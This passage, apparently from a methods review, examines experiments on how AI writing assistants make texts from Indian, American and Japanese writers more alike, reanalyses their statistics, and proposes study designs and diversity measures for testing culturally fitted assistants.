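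The emails are the best evidence that the assistant changed more than the topics, because someone requesting leave does not have to name a food or a festival. The researchers also argue that style changed, because classifiers trained on random subsets of the embedding, some with as few as 12 of its 3,072 numbers, were still less accurate on assisted texts. This is weaker evidence, since any of those numbers can reflect both topic and style. Better grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups and the fall was statistically significant only among Americans.

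### What a count of cultural references would miss

Without AI, the ratio of distinct words to all words was 0.41 standard deviations lower in Indians' texts than in Americans'. With AI, the difference shrank to 0.04 because the Indians' ratio rose. Their vocabulary became more varied within each text even as the texts became more alike. If ten people submit the same 50-word essay containing 45 different words, for example, each essay has a high ratio of 0.9, but the essays do not differ from one another. An evaluator who used this ratio to measure homogenization would have reported that the assistant increased diversity.

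The choice of subjects changed very little. Three assisted Indians and no unassisted Indians chose sushi, an early suggestion. But if three of the 60 Indians would have chosen sushi with or without the assistant, random assignment would have put all three in the assisted arm about 21 percent of the time. In Agarwal and colleagues' list of choices, 23 of the 36 assisted Indians chose an Indian public figure, or 64 percent, up from 54 percent without AI. They write that the share fell to 44 percent, or 16 of 36, but 16 is the number of different Indian names listed for the assisted arm, and several people chose the same name.

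The assistant's influence is easier to see in how people described a subject. One unassisted essay on Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one ends with "happiness and warmth". An unassisted writer prepares biryani "in Malabar style" with nutmeg and serves it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted writer praises its "rich flavors and spices". A count of cultural references would give both essays in each pair the same score, since they name the same festival or dish.

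These pairs are examples, and they do not all show the same loss. The researchers write that details such as firecrackers were missing from the assisted Diwali essays, but the assisted essay they print mentions fireworks and oil lamps. An assisted essay on Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, describes offering a special dish to the deities and is about as specific as its unassisted counterpart. To measure the loss, an evaluator could ask readers from the culture to count specific details and stock phrases per 100 words in every essay, without telling them which essays were assisted.

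Comparing only the Diwali essays also weakens the randomization. People choose their subject after the assistant has begun making suggestions, so those who choose Diwali with the assistant may differ from those who choose it without one. Assigning some participants a subject, such as a festival they named in an earlier survey, would solve this.

### Counting writers instead of pairs

The test of similarity between the cultures had 6,958 degrees of freedom, although only 118 people took part, because the researchers treated each pair of texts as a separate observation. But an unusual essay by one unassisted Indian participant lowers its similarity to the essays of all 29 unassisted Americans, so those 29 scores are not independent.

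*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for this problem, which also arises when researchers compare language models in pairs. Write the similarity of texts i and j as a general average, plus an effect for each writer, plus a remainder that belongs to the pair:

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

With M writers, the variance of the average over all pairs is

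4σₐ²/M + σₑ²/(M(M − 1)/2)

where σₐ² is the variance of the writer effects and σₑ² that of the remainders. The first term shrinks only as the number of writers grows. For example, 24 writers form 276 pairs. If writer effects account for 40 percent of the variance in the scores, the true standard error is about 3.1 times what 276 independent scores would give.

The table applies that 40 percent to the published tests. The first row uses the corresponding formula for pairs drawn from two groups. The percentage is invented, because estimating it requires the essays. The correction also depends on whether a writer who is unusual on one topic is unusual on all four. A t value above about 2 counts as statistically significant.

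| Rise in similarity | Published t | Corrected, writer effects unrelated across topics | Corrected, same writer effects in all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Indians and Americans | 17.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Among Indians | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Among Americans | 9.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Under these assumptions, the convergence between the cultures remains statistically significant after the correction, but the rise within each group may not, even though its published p-value is below 0.001.

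The same mistake appears in another test, which uses bootstrap replicates (random resamples of the data). Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 resamples and found that Indians modified a suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks on average and Americans in 59.4 percent, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.8 points across resamples. They then ran a t-test on the 200 percentages and obtained t = 6.48. With 10,000 resamples per group, t would have been about 65 without any new data. The standard deviations across resamples already estimate the standard errors, so the 4.1-point difference has a standard error of about 6.4 points and is not good evidence that Indians modified suggestions more often.

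The researchers divided the essays into 20 parts, trained the classifier on 19 and tested it on the remaining one, repeated this for each part, and compared the accuracies with a t-test (p = 0.03). These accuracies are not independent either, because any two of the 20 classifiers share most of their training essays. The researchers also don't mention keeping each writer's four texts in the same part. If those texts were split across parts, the classifier could have learned to recognize individual writers, and some of the fall in accuracy could reflect a loss of personal rather than cultural style.

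Calculated from the number of essays instead of folds, the standard error of the 7.1-point fall is about 3 points if a writer's four texts are independent and about 6 if the classifier gets all four right or all four wrong together, so the result is uncertain. The email result is more reliable because each person wrote only one email. Its fall of 23 points has a standard error of about 8.

The remedy is to treat each writer, rather than each text, as the unit of analysis. In a permutation test, the evaluator shuffles the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" among the writers of each country, keeping each person's four texts together, and recalculates the rise in similarity. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a rise at least as large as the observed one. *GRASP* (2023) uses this kind of test for disagreement between groups of raters. It shuffles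 demographic profiles among raters, keeping each rater's judgments together, because each rater contributes many judgments.

For a confidence interval, the evaluator can redraw writers with replacement, form all pairs among those drawn and recalculate the average each time. A writer drawn twice must not be paired with herself, since a text's similarity to itself is 1. Another option is the jackknife, which Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, used for average similarity. It leaves out one writer at a time and recalculates the average. If θ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the result without writer i and θ̄ the mean of these results, then

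standard error² = ((n − 1)/n) Σ (θ₍₋ᵢ₎ − θ̄)²

Even with a sound standard error, the usual threshold of about 2 can be wrong, because an average over pairs does not always follow a normal distribution (*Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes*, 2026). The permutation test does not assume a normal distribution, so it is a useful check when there are few writers.

### The model and the writer's incentives

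An earlier experiment suggested that the way a developer trains a model affects how much it homogenizes writing. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Variety across authors fell significantly with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. This is consistent with human raters favouring familiar text, but OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on example answers written by people, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the raters' preferences. Both models are now several generations old, so the result does not show how current models behave, but it is a reason to test each new one.

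Jo and Raghavan show that writers' incentives matter too. They ran two randomized trials in the United States and Britain with GPT-5 mini, which participants could prompt freely in a chat window. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote product pitches for a digital camera. Both trials randomly assigned who could use the AI and what the instructions said would earn a bonus. Half the participants competed for a limited number of bonuses for originality, while the others could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality.

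Assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 tests, covering seven embedding measures, both incentives and both trials. These tests used the jackknife, so they are stronger evidence of a homogenizing effect within groups than the tests on pairs. In the product pitches, the effect depended heavily on the incentive. On one widely used embedding measure, AI raised average similarity by 0.117 when the instructions rewarded quality and by only 0.030 when they rewarded originality.

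The AI's first complete drafts were about equally uniform under both incentives, so the difference came mainly from what people did with them. For the typical participant, AI text made up 87 percent of the pitch under the quality incentive and 67 percent under the originality incentive. People who used less of the AI's text also wrote more varied pitches, though that comparison again involves self-selection.

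In an exploratory analysis, the interaction between AI access and incentive was significant on three of the seven embedding measures for the pitches and on none for the stories. The originality condition also combined a reward for being different with competition for scarce prizes. Still, the result affects how to interpret the Indian–American experiment, which paid participants a flat two dollars. They had little reason to replace an adequate suggestion, whereas someone writing to her own boss might have a good reason to do so.

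An evaluator should choose incentives that resemble real use and keep them the same in every arm. If a developer introduces a new assistant with the advice to "write in your own voice", the advice alone could make the texts more varied. Incentives can also change unassisted writing. For example, an Indian writer who wants to stand out may avoid writing about Diwali because she expects everyone else to choose it.

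### Choosing the design, the tasks and the writers

In a between-subjects design, each person writes either with the assistant or without it. Agarwal and colleagues used this design and suggest that later studies have the same person do both, which would show whether individuals change. The regression on paired texts also requires each person to write both ways. The order matters because people can pick up a chatbot's words and use them minutes later, as Yakura and colleagues found, so a text written after an assisted one may still show the assistant's influence.

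In one design, everyone writes a first text alone and is then randomly assigned to write a second text either alone or with the assistant. Each writer's second text can be compared with their first, and the people who write alone twice show how much texts change through practice, fatigue or chance. The evaluator should rotate the topics so that a difference between two topics isn't mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

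The first text also makes the comparison more precise. If the scores of a person's two texts correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36 percent of the variance in the second, so 64 writers give about the same precision as 100 without the adjustment. The two texts should be of the same kind. The baseline in Jo and Raghavan's story trial was a set of outlines that participants wrote before they had access to AI, but they point out that similarity scores for outlines and finished stories are not directly comparable.

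A task can reveal a loss of cultural variation only if people from different cultures would do it differently without AI. Agarwal and colleagues based their tasks on Hofstede's model of culture as an onion. The essays about food, a public figure and a festival correspond to its outer layers of symbols, heroes and rituals, and the email corresponds to its core of values. A product pitch with a fixed list of specifications leaves far less room for cultural differences. An evaluator can check a task in a small trial without AI, and should replace it if the groups' texts don't differ. Few users need help explaining why they like a food, so the tasks should also include writing that people do use assistants for.

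If participants in the unassisted arm use outside AI, their writing will resemble the assisted arm's, and the study will understate the homogenizing pressure. Jo and Raghavan required full-screen mode and blocked pasting from other windows. They also saved the text every five seconds, which showed whether a participant paused and revised as people normally do. They acknowledge that participants could still copy text from a second device.

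Deciding who counts as a member of a culture is harder. Agarwal and colleagues included only people who were born in India or the United States and had lived there all their lives. Of the Indian participants, 72 percent were male and 85 percent had a university degree, and together they reported 18 languages. Only 48 percent of the American participants were male, so some of the differences between the two groups may be due to gender. The makeup of the Indian sample does not bias the comparison between Indians who wrote with and without the assistant, because they were assigned at random, but it limits which Indians the result describes.

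For a minority language, choosing participants by country would admit people who do not speak the language and exclude speakers who have moved abroad. It is better to ask people what they speak at home, what language they write in, and whether they consider themselves members of the community. A question about someone's culture just before she writes may prompt her to write in a way she thinks is typical of it, so the evaluator should ask about eligibility in a separate survey well before the study, or at the end, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

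Dropout can also make the two arms differ, for instance if slow typists leave the unassisted arm more often. If each of 60 people had an even chance of either arm, a split at least as unequal as 24 and 36 would occur about 15 percent of the time, so the imbalance among the Indian participants is no evidence of such a problem. It is still a reason to report how many people started and left in each arm. Where only a few dozen speakers are available, asking each for more texts helps less than it seems to, because the extra texts give a more accurate measure of the same people but don't show how other speakers would write.

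## Randomized tests of an assistant fitted to the writer's culture

A developer whose assistant pulls writers toward a foreign style may try fitting it to the writers' own style instead. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. In a controlled experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote workplace emails without AI, with an AI draft that matched the usual style of their country, and with a draft that did not. The matched drafts hardly changed either group's average style. Steering writers toward their group's average would produce the same result, so that result wouldn't support a developer's claim to have removed the assistant's pull on writers.

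### Emails to a boss in Japan and the United States

The experiment uses a distinction made by the anthropologist Edward Hall. In high-context communication, common in Japan, people hint and rely on shared understanding. In low-context communication, common in the United States, people say directly what they mean.

Each participant wrote three emails to a boss, in Japanese or English: one asking for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one objecting to a new way of collecting data, and one refusing to lead another project. Everyone wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, participants could press a button to get an AI draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was direct and the other indirect, and the researchers varied the order. They also rotated the three situations, so each came first for some participants.

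The researchers generated 54 drafts by prompting GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and Japanese for nine candidate situations. For each type of email, they chose the situation with the largest gap between its most and least indirect drafts and used those two. All three indirect drafts came from Japanese prompts and all three direct ones from English prompts. The indirect drafts are therefore expected forms, because a model wrote them when the language implied a Japanese writer. The indirect leave request contains five apologies, while the direct one includes the phrase "truly not an option for me" about missing the wedding. Both groups received the same drafts in translation.

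The style score is the number of high-context markers per 100 words. Some markers, such as hedges, signal indirectness, and others, such as apologies, soften an imposition. Without AI, Japanese participants scored significantly higher than Americans, mainly because they used more intensifiers, polite request forms and apologies.

| Writers | Draft | Average change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email from the draft |
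|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Indirect (matched) | +0.23 | 90% |
| Japanese | Direct (mismatched) | −3.70 | 87% |
| American | Direct (matched) | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | Indirect (mismatched) | +4.90 | 94% |

The paper reports only the sizes of these changes. Their signs follow from its averages over both groups, +2.60 for the indirect draft and −2.09 for the direct one. Even the matched drafts moved each group slightly toward its own stereotype, though these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

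### A strong pull toward a nearby target

If an assistant pulls writing toward a target q with strength λ, a group's average changes by λ(q − μ), where μ is its unassisted average. A small change can therefore mean either a weak pull or a target close to μ. The mismatched drafts moved the same people by several markers, which shows that their pull was strong. Japanese participants kept even more of the matched draft than of the mismatched one, so there is no sign that the matched draft's pull was weaker.

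Participants given the same situation and type of draft all saw the same text. When the draft matched their culture, Japanese participants' final emails were on average 90 percent draft text. An employee who would have apologized once and a colleague who would have apologized four times therefore submitted largely the same email. The group's average changed little because the draft happened to be close to it, but the differences between individuals probably shrank.

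The shrinkage is an inference, because the paper shows a standard deviation only for the unassisted emails, as error bars in a chart. It announces a dataset of all 771 emails but does not link to it.

The published regression allows a rough estimate of how the spread of scores differed with assistance. With 175 people, the difference between the two drafts has a standard error of about 0.185. If assisted scores vary around the regression's prediction with a standard deviation s, that standard error should be about s√(2/175), so s is about 1.7. The standard error of the coefficient for the unassisted score implies that unassisted scores had a standard deviation of at least 2.5. The spread with assistance would then be about 70 percent or less of the spread without it. This calculation pools both groups and both drafts, and differences between the three situations may inflate the unassisted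 figure. Comparing standard deviations within each group, draft and situation in the dataset would settle the matter.

The experiment by Baumler and colleagues supports the inference. Each participant edited a separate AI draft of a personal text, based on details they had supplied. The edited texts were still much more alike in style across writers than the unassisted texts, by 1.42 standard deviations. Sakai and colleagues gave everyone the same draft, which should make texts even more alike.

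The Japanese participants also disagreed about which draft felt more natural. Forty-nine percent chose the indirect one, 19 percent chose the direct one, 23 percent found both equally natural, and 9 percent found neither natural. A draft fitted to "the Japanese style" therefore suits some Japanese employees much better than others.

### How much of a writer's own style carried over

Sakai and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in a writer's score from the unassisted score and other variables. The coefficient for the unassisted score is −0.93. The change is the assisted score minus the unassisted one, so a writer whose unassisted score was one marker higher than a compatriot's had an assisted score only 0.07 higher. In the regression test for paired texts, a slope of 0.07 means a pull of 0.93.

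With the direct draft, scores fell further among people with higher unassisted scores. The researchers interpret the coefficient as smaller shifts among these people, but it reflects the direction of the change as well as its size. The coefficient would be exactly −1 if the assisted emails were unrelated to how their writers normally write.

Noise could explain much of this result. Each person wrote only one unassisted email, in a different situation from the two assisted ones. If R is the reliability of that single email as a measure of the person's style, the corrected slope is 0.07/R, which is 0.14 if R is 0.5 and 0.35 if R is 0.2. Noise probably doesn't explain all of it, because a corrected slope of 0.9 would require an R of about 0.08, and one email would then be almost useless for predicting how the same person writes the next.

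Comparing the two drafts avoids the noisy unassisted score. A group's average with the indirect draft should differ from its average with the direct draft by the pull, λ, times the difference between the drafts. The averages differ by 3.93 markers for the Japanese and 5.43 for the Americans. If the translated drafts were equally far apart in both languages and the pull was the same for both drafts, the Japanese pull was about 72 percent of the American one. Since the American pull should be at most 1, the Japanese pull could then be no higher than 0.72, and at least 28 percent of a Japanese writer's own style would have carried over. A pull of 0.72 is still strong, but weaker than the regression suggests. Sakai and colleagues point out that sending a superior an email that is not polite enough is riskier in Japan, which may have led people there to edit more.

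### Order, selection and the choice of markers

Because the unassisted email always came first, tiredness or practice could have affected the two assisted ones. This hardly matters for the mismatched drafts, which moved the groups several markers in opposite directions, but it matters more for the matched drafts. If Japanese participants' later emails would have contained half a marker less even without a draft, the matched draft raised their score by 0.73 instead of the measured 0.23.

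The researchers chose drafts that contrasted as much as possible, to give the manipulation the best chance of having an effect. Across all 54 drafts, Japanese prompts produced an average of 10.48 markers per 100 words and English prompts 7.75, a difference of about 2.7. In both groups, the final emails differed between the two conditions by more than that, so an ordinary assistant would probably move writers less than these drafts did.

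The analysis includes only people who opened both drafts. Of the participants whose uptake the paper reports, 86 of 89 Japanese opened both, but only 89 of 139 Americans did. Some Americans who opened neither wanted to write in their own words or distrusted AI with delicate matters. Excluding people who did not open both drafts changes how the two countries compare. Among those who opened both, the mismatched draft moved Americans more than Japanese (4.90 and 3.70). If the excluded participants' style had not changed, the averages for everyone offered a draft would be about 3.1 for Americans and 3.6 for Japanese. The true American figure may differ somewhat because some of the excluded people opened one draft.

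The markers may reflect how a model portrays Japanese communication. The researchers took most of them from earlier studies, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose others, and kept the proposals that two researchers agreed on. Claude also wrote two of the three indirect drafts, so it helped produce both the measure and the drafts being measured. The list counts "I hope this email finds you well" as a high-context phrase, yet Gemini's direct draft opens with it. As a check, two of the researchers judged which draft in each of three pairs was more high-context. They agreed with the scores every time, but these were the pairs whose scores differed most.

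A single bilingual coder counted the markers in English translations and consulted the Japanese originals. Counting in translation allows the same list of markers to be used for both groups, but Japanese also expresses deference through verb forms that English lacks. For an evaluation, native speakers should draw up the list from unassisted emails in their own language before they see any model output. They can then test whether scores based on the list rank new unassisted emails as other native readers would.

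### Other experiments with adapted assistants

In the writing experiment in *Fluent but Foreign*, by Agarwal and colleagues, essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to unassisted Indian writing than essays written with GPT-4o, both without and with the instruction to Sarvam-M that its user was Indian. The analysis treats each person's four essays as independent, so the evidence for these small gains is weaker than the published p-values of 0.028 and 0.009 suggest. The groups without AI and with GPT-4o are the same sizes, 24 and 36, as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment. If the researchers reused those essays, they did not randomly assign people between the old groups and the new ones.

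The outcome measure, average similarity to a group's essays, also gives higher scores to more typical text. Suppose unassisted Indian essays have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another. An essay in their exact average direction would score √0.5, or about 0.71. An assistant that made everyone write that average essay would therefore score higher than Indians writing alone. The paper does not report how similar the unassisted essays were to one another, which is the score to expect if the AI's effect were completely removed.

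Zhang (2025) had 52 people each write emails under several conditions, varying the politeness strategies in the AI suggestions. Writers tended to mirror the type of politeness in the suggestions, and non-native speakers of English were more affected. This fits the finding that people adopt the style of a draft, and it means that a single setting fitted to a culture may influence some members of a group more than others.

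Most other experiments on cultural or dialectal fit concern chatbots that answer questions. In the largest, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang answered difficult questions about short videos, with suggestions in standard American English or in their own variety. Speakers of African American English accepted the standard-English suggestions slightly more often (0.12 standard deviations) and trusted that version more. Among speakers of Queer slang, the difference in acceptance was not significant. They felt more socially connected to the version that used their slang but also found it more frustrating. One participant objected to the kind of exaggeration that marks a caricature: "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly."

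The statistical analysis covers only the participants, about 80 percent, who recognized the intended variety in the suggestions. Leaving out people who found the dialect unconvincing should have favoured the adapted version, which makes its poor results among speakers of African American English more notable. *Finding A Voice* (2025) likewise found that text chatbots using African American English did no better than standard-English ones, even among speakers of the dialect, although listeners preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations.

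These results don't carry over directly to writing assistants, because a chatbot addresses the user, while a writing assistant produces text the user will sign. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared two kinds of dialect-adapted replies and often judged features that were natural in a user's message to be wrong for an assistant's reply. Those features might be right in an email under the user's own name. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah and Cunningham, 2025) does cover writing tools, using interviews and observations with 13 Black Americans. Participants found it hurtful when a tool corrected names and expressions common in their community, but the researchers also see a risk in tools that imitate the community's language.

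If people dislike an adapted assistant and reject its suggestions, their texts will resemble unassisted writing, and evaluators may wrongly conclude that the measure removed the pressure. Newer training methods are designed to avoid caricature. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) penalizes replies that adapt too little or too much. The method made a small model adapt more to a user's dialect without inserting dialect for speakers of standard English, but the paper reports no trial with users.

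### A design with five arms

None of these experiments can distinguish removal from steering, because each lacks at least one necessary comparison. A better design randomly assigns writers to five arms. The table shows what each arm contributes and what it would yield in the example of politeness markers, where unassisted members average 8 per 100 words with a standard deviation of 3. The measure has a cultural setting with a target of 8 for the group's own culture and 14 for the wrong one. Its pull is 0.1 in the third column, which is close to removal, and 0.4 in the fourth. Standard deviations are in brackets.

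| Arm | What it contributes | Measure with weak pull | Measure with strong pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Shows how texts change without an assistant | 8.0 (3.0) | 8.0 (3.0) |
| Default assistant | Shows whether there is any pressure to remove | 5.6 (1.8) | 5.6 (1.8) |
| Measure, own culture | Tests the product as users would get it | 8.0 (2.7) | 8.0 (1.8) |
| Measure, wrong culture | Shows whether writers follow the cultural setting | 8.6 (2.7) | 10.4 (1.8) |
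| Fitted to the individual | Shows whether help needs a cultural target at all | 7.5 (2.8) | 7.5 (2.8) |

With the own-culture setting, the average is 8.0 whether the assistant's influence is weak or strong. The wrong-culture arm distinguishes the two cases, because writers whom the assistant barely influences will also barely follow a wrong setting. It also rules out the explanation that a general improvement, such as clearer suggestions, brought the writing closer to the group's style, since both settings would include that improvement. The mismatched drafts served the same purpose in the experiment by Sakai and colleagues.

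The evaluator should choose a wrong culture whose expected form is clearly different and that the model handles equally well in the same language. Sampling the model first shows whether the cultural setting changes its output. It may not for a minority language, and the wrong-culture arm would then be uninformative. People may also edit ill-fitting suggestions more heavily, as the Japanese participants did, so this arm tends to understate the pull toward the expected form. A measure without a cultural setting, such as showing fewer suggestions, doesn't need this arm.

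The individually fitted arm could use an assistant such as *PersonaMail*, which learns one person's preferences for emails. If this assistant preserves more of the spread than the culture-fitted one at a similar level of AI reliance, the loss of variety comes from the shared target and is not an unavoidable result of assistance. The in-between figures in the table assume a very good fit, with the assistant supplying 80 percent of the text in a style that is 90 percent the writer's own.

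Participants in all five arms should supply a writing sample, even though only one arm uses it, so that everyone does the same preparation. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people in the personalized condition knew that suggestions would come only from passages they had highlighted while reading, which may have changed how they read and wrote. The writing sample must be separate from the texts used to measure the writer's unassisted style. Otherwise, the assistant would copy the chance features of a particular email, and the evaluator would count them as preserved personal style.

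The assistant should generate new suggestions for each writer, as it does in real use. Showing every writer the same prewritten draft gives the experimenter more control but exaggerates the loss of variety.

### Unassisted texts before and after

Before being assigned to an arm, each writer should produce two unassisted texts on different days. The correlation between them estimates the reliability of a single text, R, which Sakai and colleagues could not calculate. If the assisted task will use a new situation, the two texts should also come from different situations, and the average for each situation should be subtracted before calculating the correlation. With 155 writers across all five arms and an R of 0.5, the estimate's 95 percent margin of error is about 0.12. The average of the two texts is also a better baseline than either alone, with a reliability of 2R/(1 + R), or 0.67 when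 R is 0.5.

A later text written without the assistant shows whether writers keep using the forms the assistant promoted. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, participants still used a chatbot's words after three minutes. *Mind the Style* (2026), however, found no clear effect of a chatbot's style on the length or general style of users' messages during short, task-focused chats. An evaluator should therefore look for specific wordings from the model's list of expected forms as well as a general change in style. Participants should write the later text at least a week after the assisted one, and preferably after several weeks of regular use, because a single session may have no measurable effect.

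If writers in the own-culture arm now use those wordings more often than writers in the arm without AI, the assistant has changed how people write on their own. The wrong-culture arm provides a check, since its writers should have picked up different wordings. In that case, the measure would have to be judged against texts written before randomization.

### Analysing everyone assigned

Analyzing everyone in their assigned arm, including people who never opened a suggestion, gives the effect of offering the assistant. Dividing the average effect by the share who used the assistant estimates the average effect on users, provided the offer did not affect people who didn't use it. With the mismatched draft, an average change of 3.1 among all Americans and an uptake of 64 percent would give 3.1/0.64, or about 4.8.

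Spread does not work this way, because a mixture of users and non-users can look varied. Suppose 64 percent of an arm use the default assistant and average 5.6 markers with a standard deviation of 1.8, while the others still average 8 with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the whole arm is

0.64 × 1.8² + 0.36 × 3² + 0.64 × 0.36 × (8 − 5.6)² = 6.64

The standard deviation is then 2.6, or 86 percent of the unassisted value, even though the spread among users has fallen by 40 percent. The evaluator should therefore report uptake and AI reliance for each arm next to the spread. A second version of the task that shows everyone suggestions without a click would greatly reduce this selection, but it would be less like ordinary use.

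### How many writers a test of spread needs

Sakai and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences in averages. A test of spread needs its own calculation. If scores are normally distributed and each of two arms has n writers, the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations has a variance of about 1/(n − 1). Let r be the true ratio. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power then requires

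n = 1 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / ln r)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. For a fall in spread to 60 percent, ln 0.6 is −0.511, so n = 1 + (2.80/0.511)², or about 31 writers per arm. A fall to 80 percent takes about 160 writers per arm, and a fall to 90 percent, where ln 0.9 is −0.105, takes about 700. Five arms need about 155 writers in total to detect the strong pull in the example and about 3,500 to detect the weak one.

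By the same formula, 86 writers are enough to detect a fall to about 74 percent. The Japanese emails Sakai and colleagues have already collected could therefore show a loss as large as the rough estimate above.

The wrong-culture arm can reduce the number of writers needed, because the pull then shows up as a difference between averages. In the example, a pull of 0.1 produces a difference of 0.6 markers between the two settings, which takes about 320 writers per arm to detect instead of 700. A pull of 0.4 produces a difference of 2.4 markers, and about ten writers per arm are enough. These numbers depend on the wrong target being as far away as it is here, at 14 markers, and the evaluator would still have to measure spread to know how much variety the group has lost.

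The formula underestimates how many writers are needed when the test uses real texts. Marker counts often include a few very high values, and if their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 5 instead of the normal distribution's 3, the test needs roughly twice as many writers. Random variation in the assistant's suggestions also hides part of the loss of spread. If the targets in the example vary with a standard deviation of 2, a pull of 0.4 lowers the observed spread to 66 percent instead of 60, and the test needs about 45 writers per arm instead of 31. Adjusting for the earlier unassisted texts helps less than it does with averages. At a correlation of 0.6, it reduces the number of writers needed by at most about 13 percent, compared with 36 percent for averages.

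If a minority language has only 60 available writers, five arms would have 12 people each and could reliably detect only a fall in spread to about 43 percent. Two arms of 30 could detect a fall to about 60 percent. An evaluator could instead have each person write with several versions of the assistant on different days, in random order, and also write one text unassisted. The effects of one version may carry over to the next, but each person serves as their own comparison, and the wrong-culture version can reveal a strong pull even in a small group.

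## Measuring variety within and between groups

After a randomized study, the evaluator needs to quantify how varied the texts from each arm are. People use "diversity" for four quantities: the variety within one text, the variety among one person's texts, the spread within a group, and the difference between groups. A measure against homogenization can raise one of these and leave another low, so a developer who reports that diversity has recovered should say which one they mean.

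The table adds a second cultural group to the example of politeness markers. Members of the first group still average 8 markers per 100 words, and members of the second average 3. The standard deviation among members is 3 in both groups. Each person's emails vary around her average with a standard deviation of 2. The figures assume that the assistant moves every email toward its target.

| Quantity | No assistant | Default (pull 0.4, target 2) | Weaker pull (0.1, target 2) | Steering (pull 0.4, targets 10 and 2) |
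|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among one person's emails | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation among members | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Difference between group averages | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

The weaker pull, which is close to removal, returns all three quantities to near their unassisted values. Steering restores only the difference between the groups, which ends up larger than it was without an assistant.

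The table omits variety within a single text because neither removal nor steering changes it in a predictable direction. One measure of this variety is the share of distinct words, which rose among the Indian participants in the 2024 experiment. This share falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so an evaluator should calculate it from the same number of words in each text.

Variety among one person's texts is easy to overlook. Most people write differently to a sister than to a landlord, and an assistant that aims for the same style on every occasion narrows that range. An assistant fitted to the individual could preserve every difference between people while making each person's messages sound the same. To detect this, the evaluator needs several texts from each writer, written for different readers.

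Each of these quantities also has several components. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). If writers still mention eleven festivals but 90 percent of the writers choose Diwali, variety stays the same but balance falls sharply. If they choose the eleven festivals evenly and describe each as a time of "happiness and warmth", the festivals are as varied as before but the descriptions have little disparity.

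### Average distance and divergence

The most common measure for texts is the average pairwise distance. With n texts, it is

D = (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ d(i, j)

where the sum covers every pair once and d is often one minus cosine similarity. Three essays with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so the average is 0.4. Some researchers include each text's distance of 0 from itself, which makes small samples look less varied. With 24 texts and a true average of 0.5, the result would be 0.479, and with 36 it would be 0.486.

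The average distance between texts falls only slightly when many people submit the same few texts. Suppose 100 writers produce completely different essays, with a distance of 1 between any two. If an assistant instead leads them to ten stock essays, each used by ten people, the average falls only to 0.91, because two writers picked at random will usually have different stock essays. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, found a real case among programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, although its output contained many clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

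Su and colleagues tested 21 measures that work on embeddings. They built sets of 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, varying only the number of topics, their evenness or their separation, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance did about half as well on these sentences as on simulated data, and the researchers advise against using it. Graph entropy, calculated from a network of the texts, did best, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88 (1 is a perfect ordering). No measure responded to only one of the three components.

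The benchmark used large, fixed-size samples of single sentences, so it does not show which measure works best for a few dozen emails. Averaging the squared distances between texts also lets the evaluator calculate the pull from a change in the average, and split the average into parts within and between groups. This is possible because the average is twice the variance, and a pull of λ multiplies it by (1 − λ)². The evaluator should report average distance together with a measure that detects repetition.

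Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions over forms, such as greetings. With x as their midpoint and H as the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, the formula given earlier can also be written

JS(p, q) = H(x) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when the distributions have no form in common. Suppose one writer opens 80 percent of her emails with "Dear" and 20 percent with "Hello", and another does the reverse. The midpoint is an even split, which has an entropy of 1. Each writer's entropy is 0.72, so the divergence is the difference, 0.28. If an assistant that uses both greetings equally pulls both writers with a strength of 0.4, each writer's shares become 68 and 32 percent and the divergence falls to 0.10.

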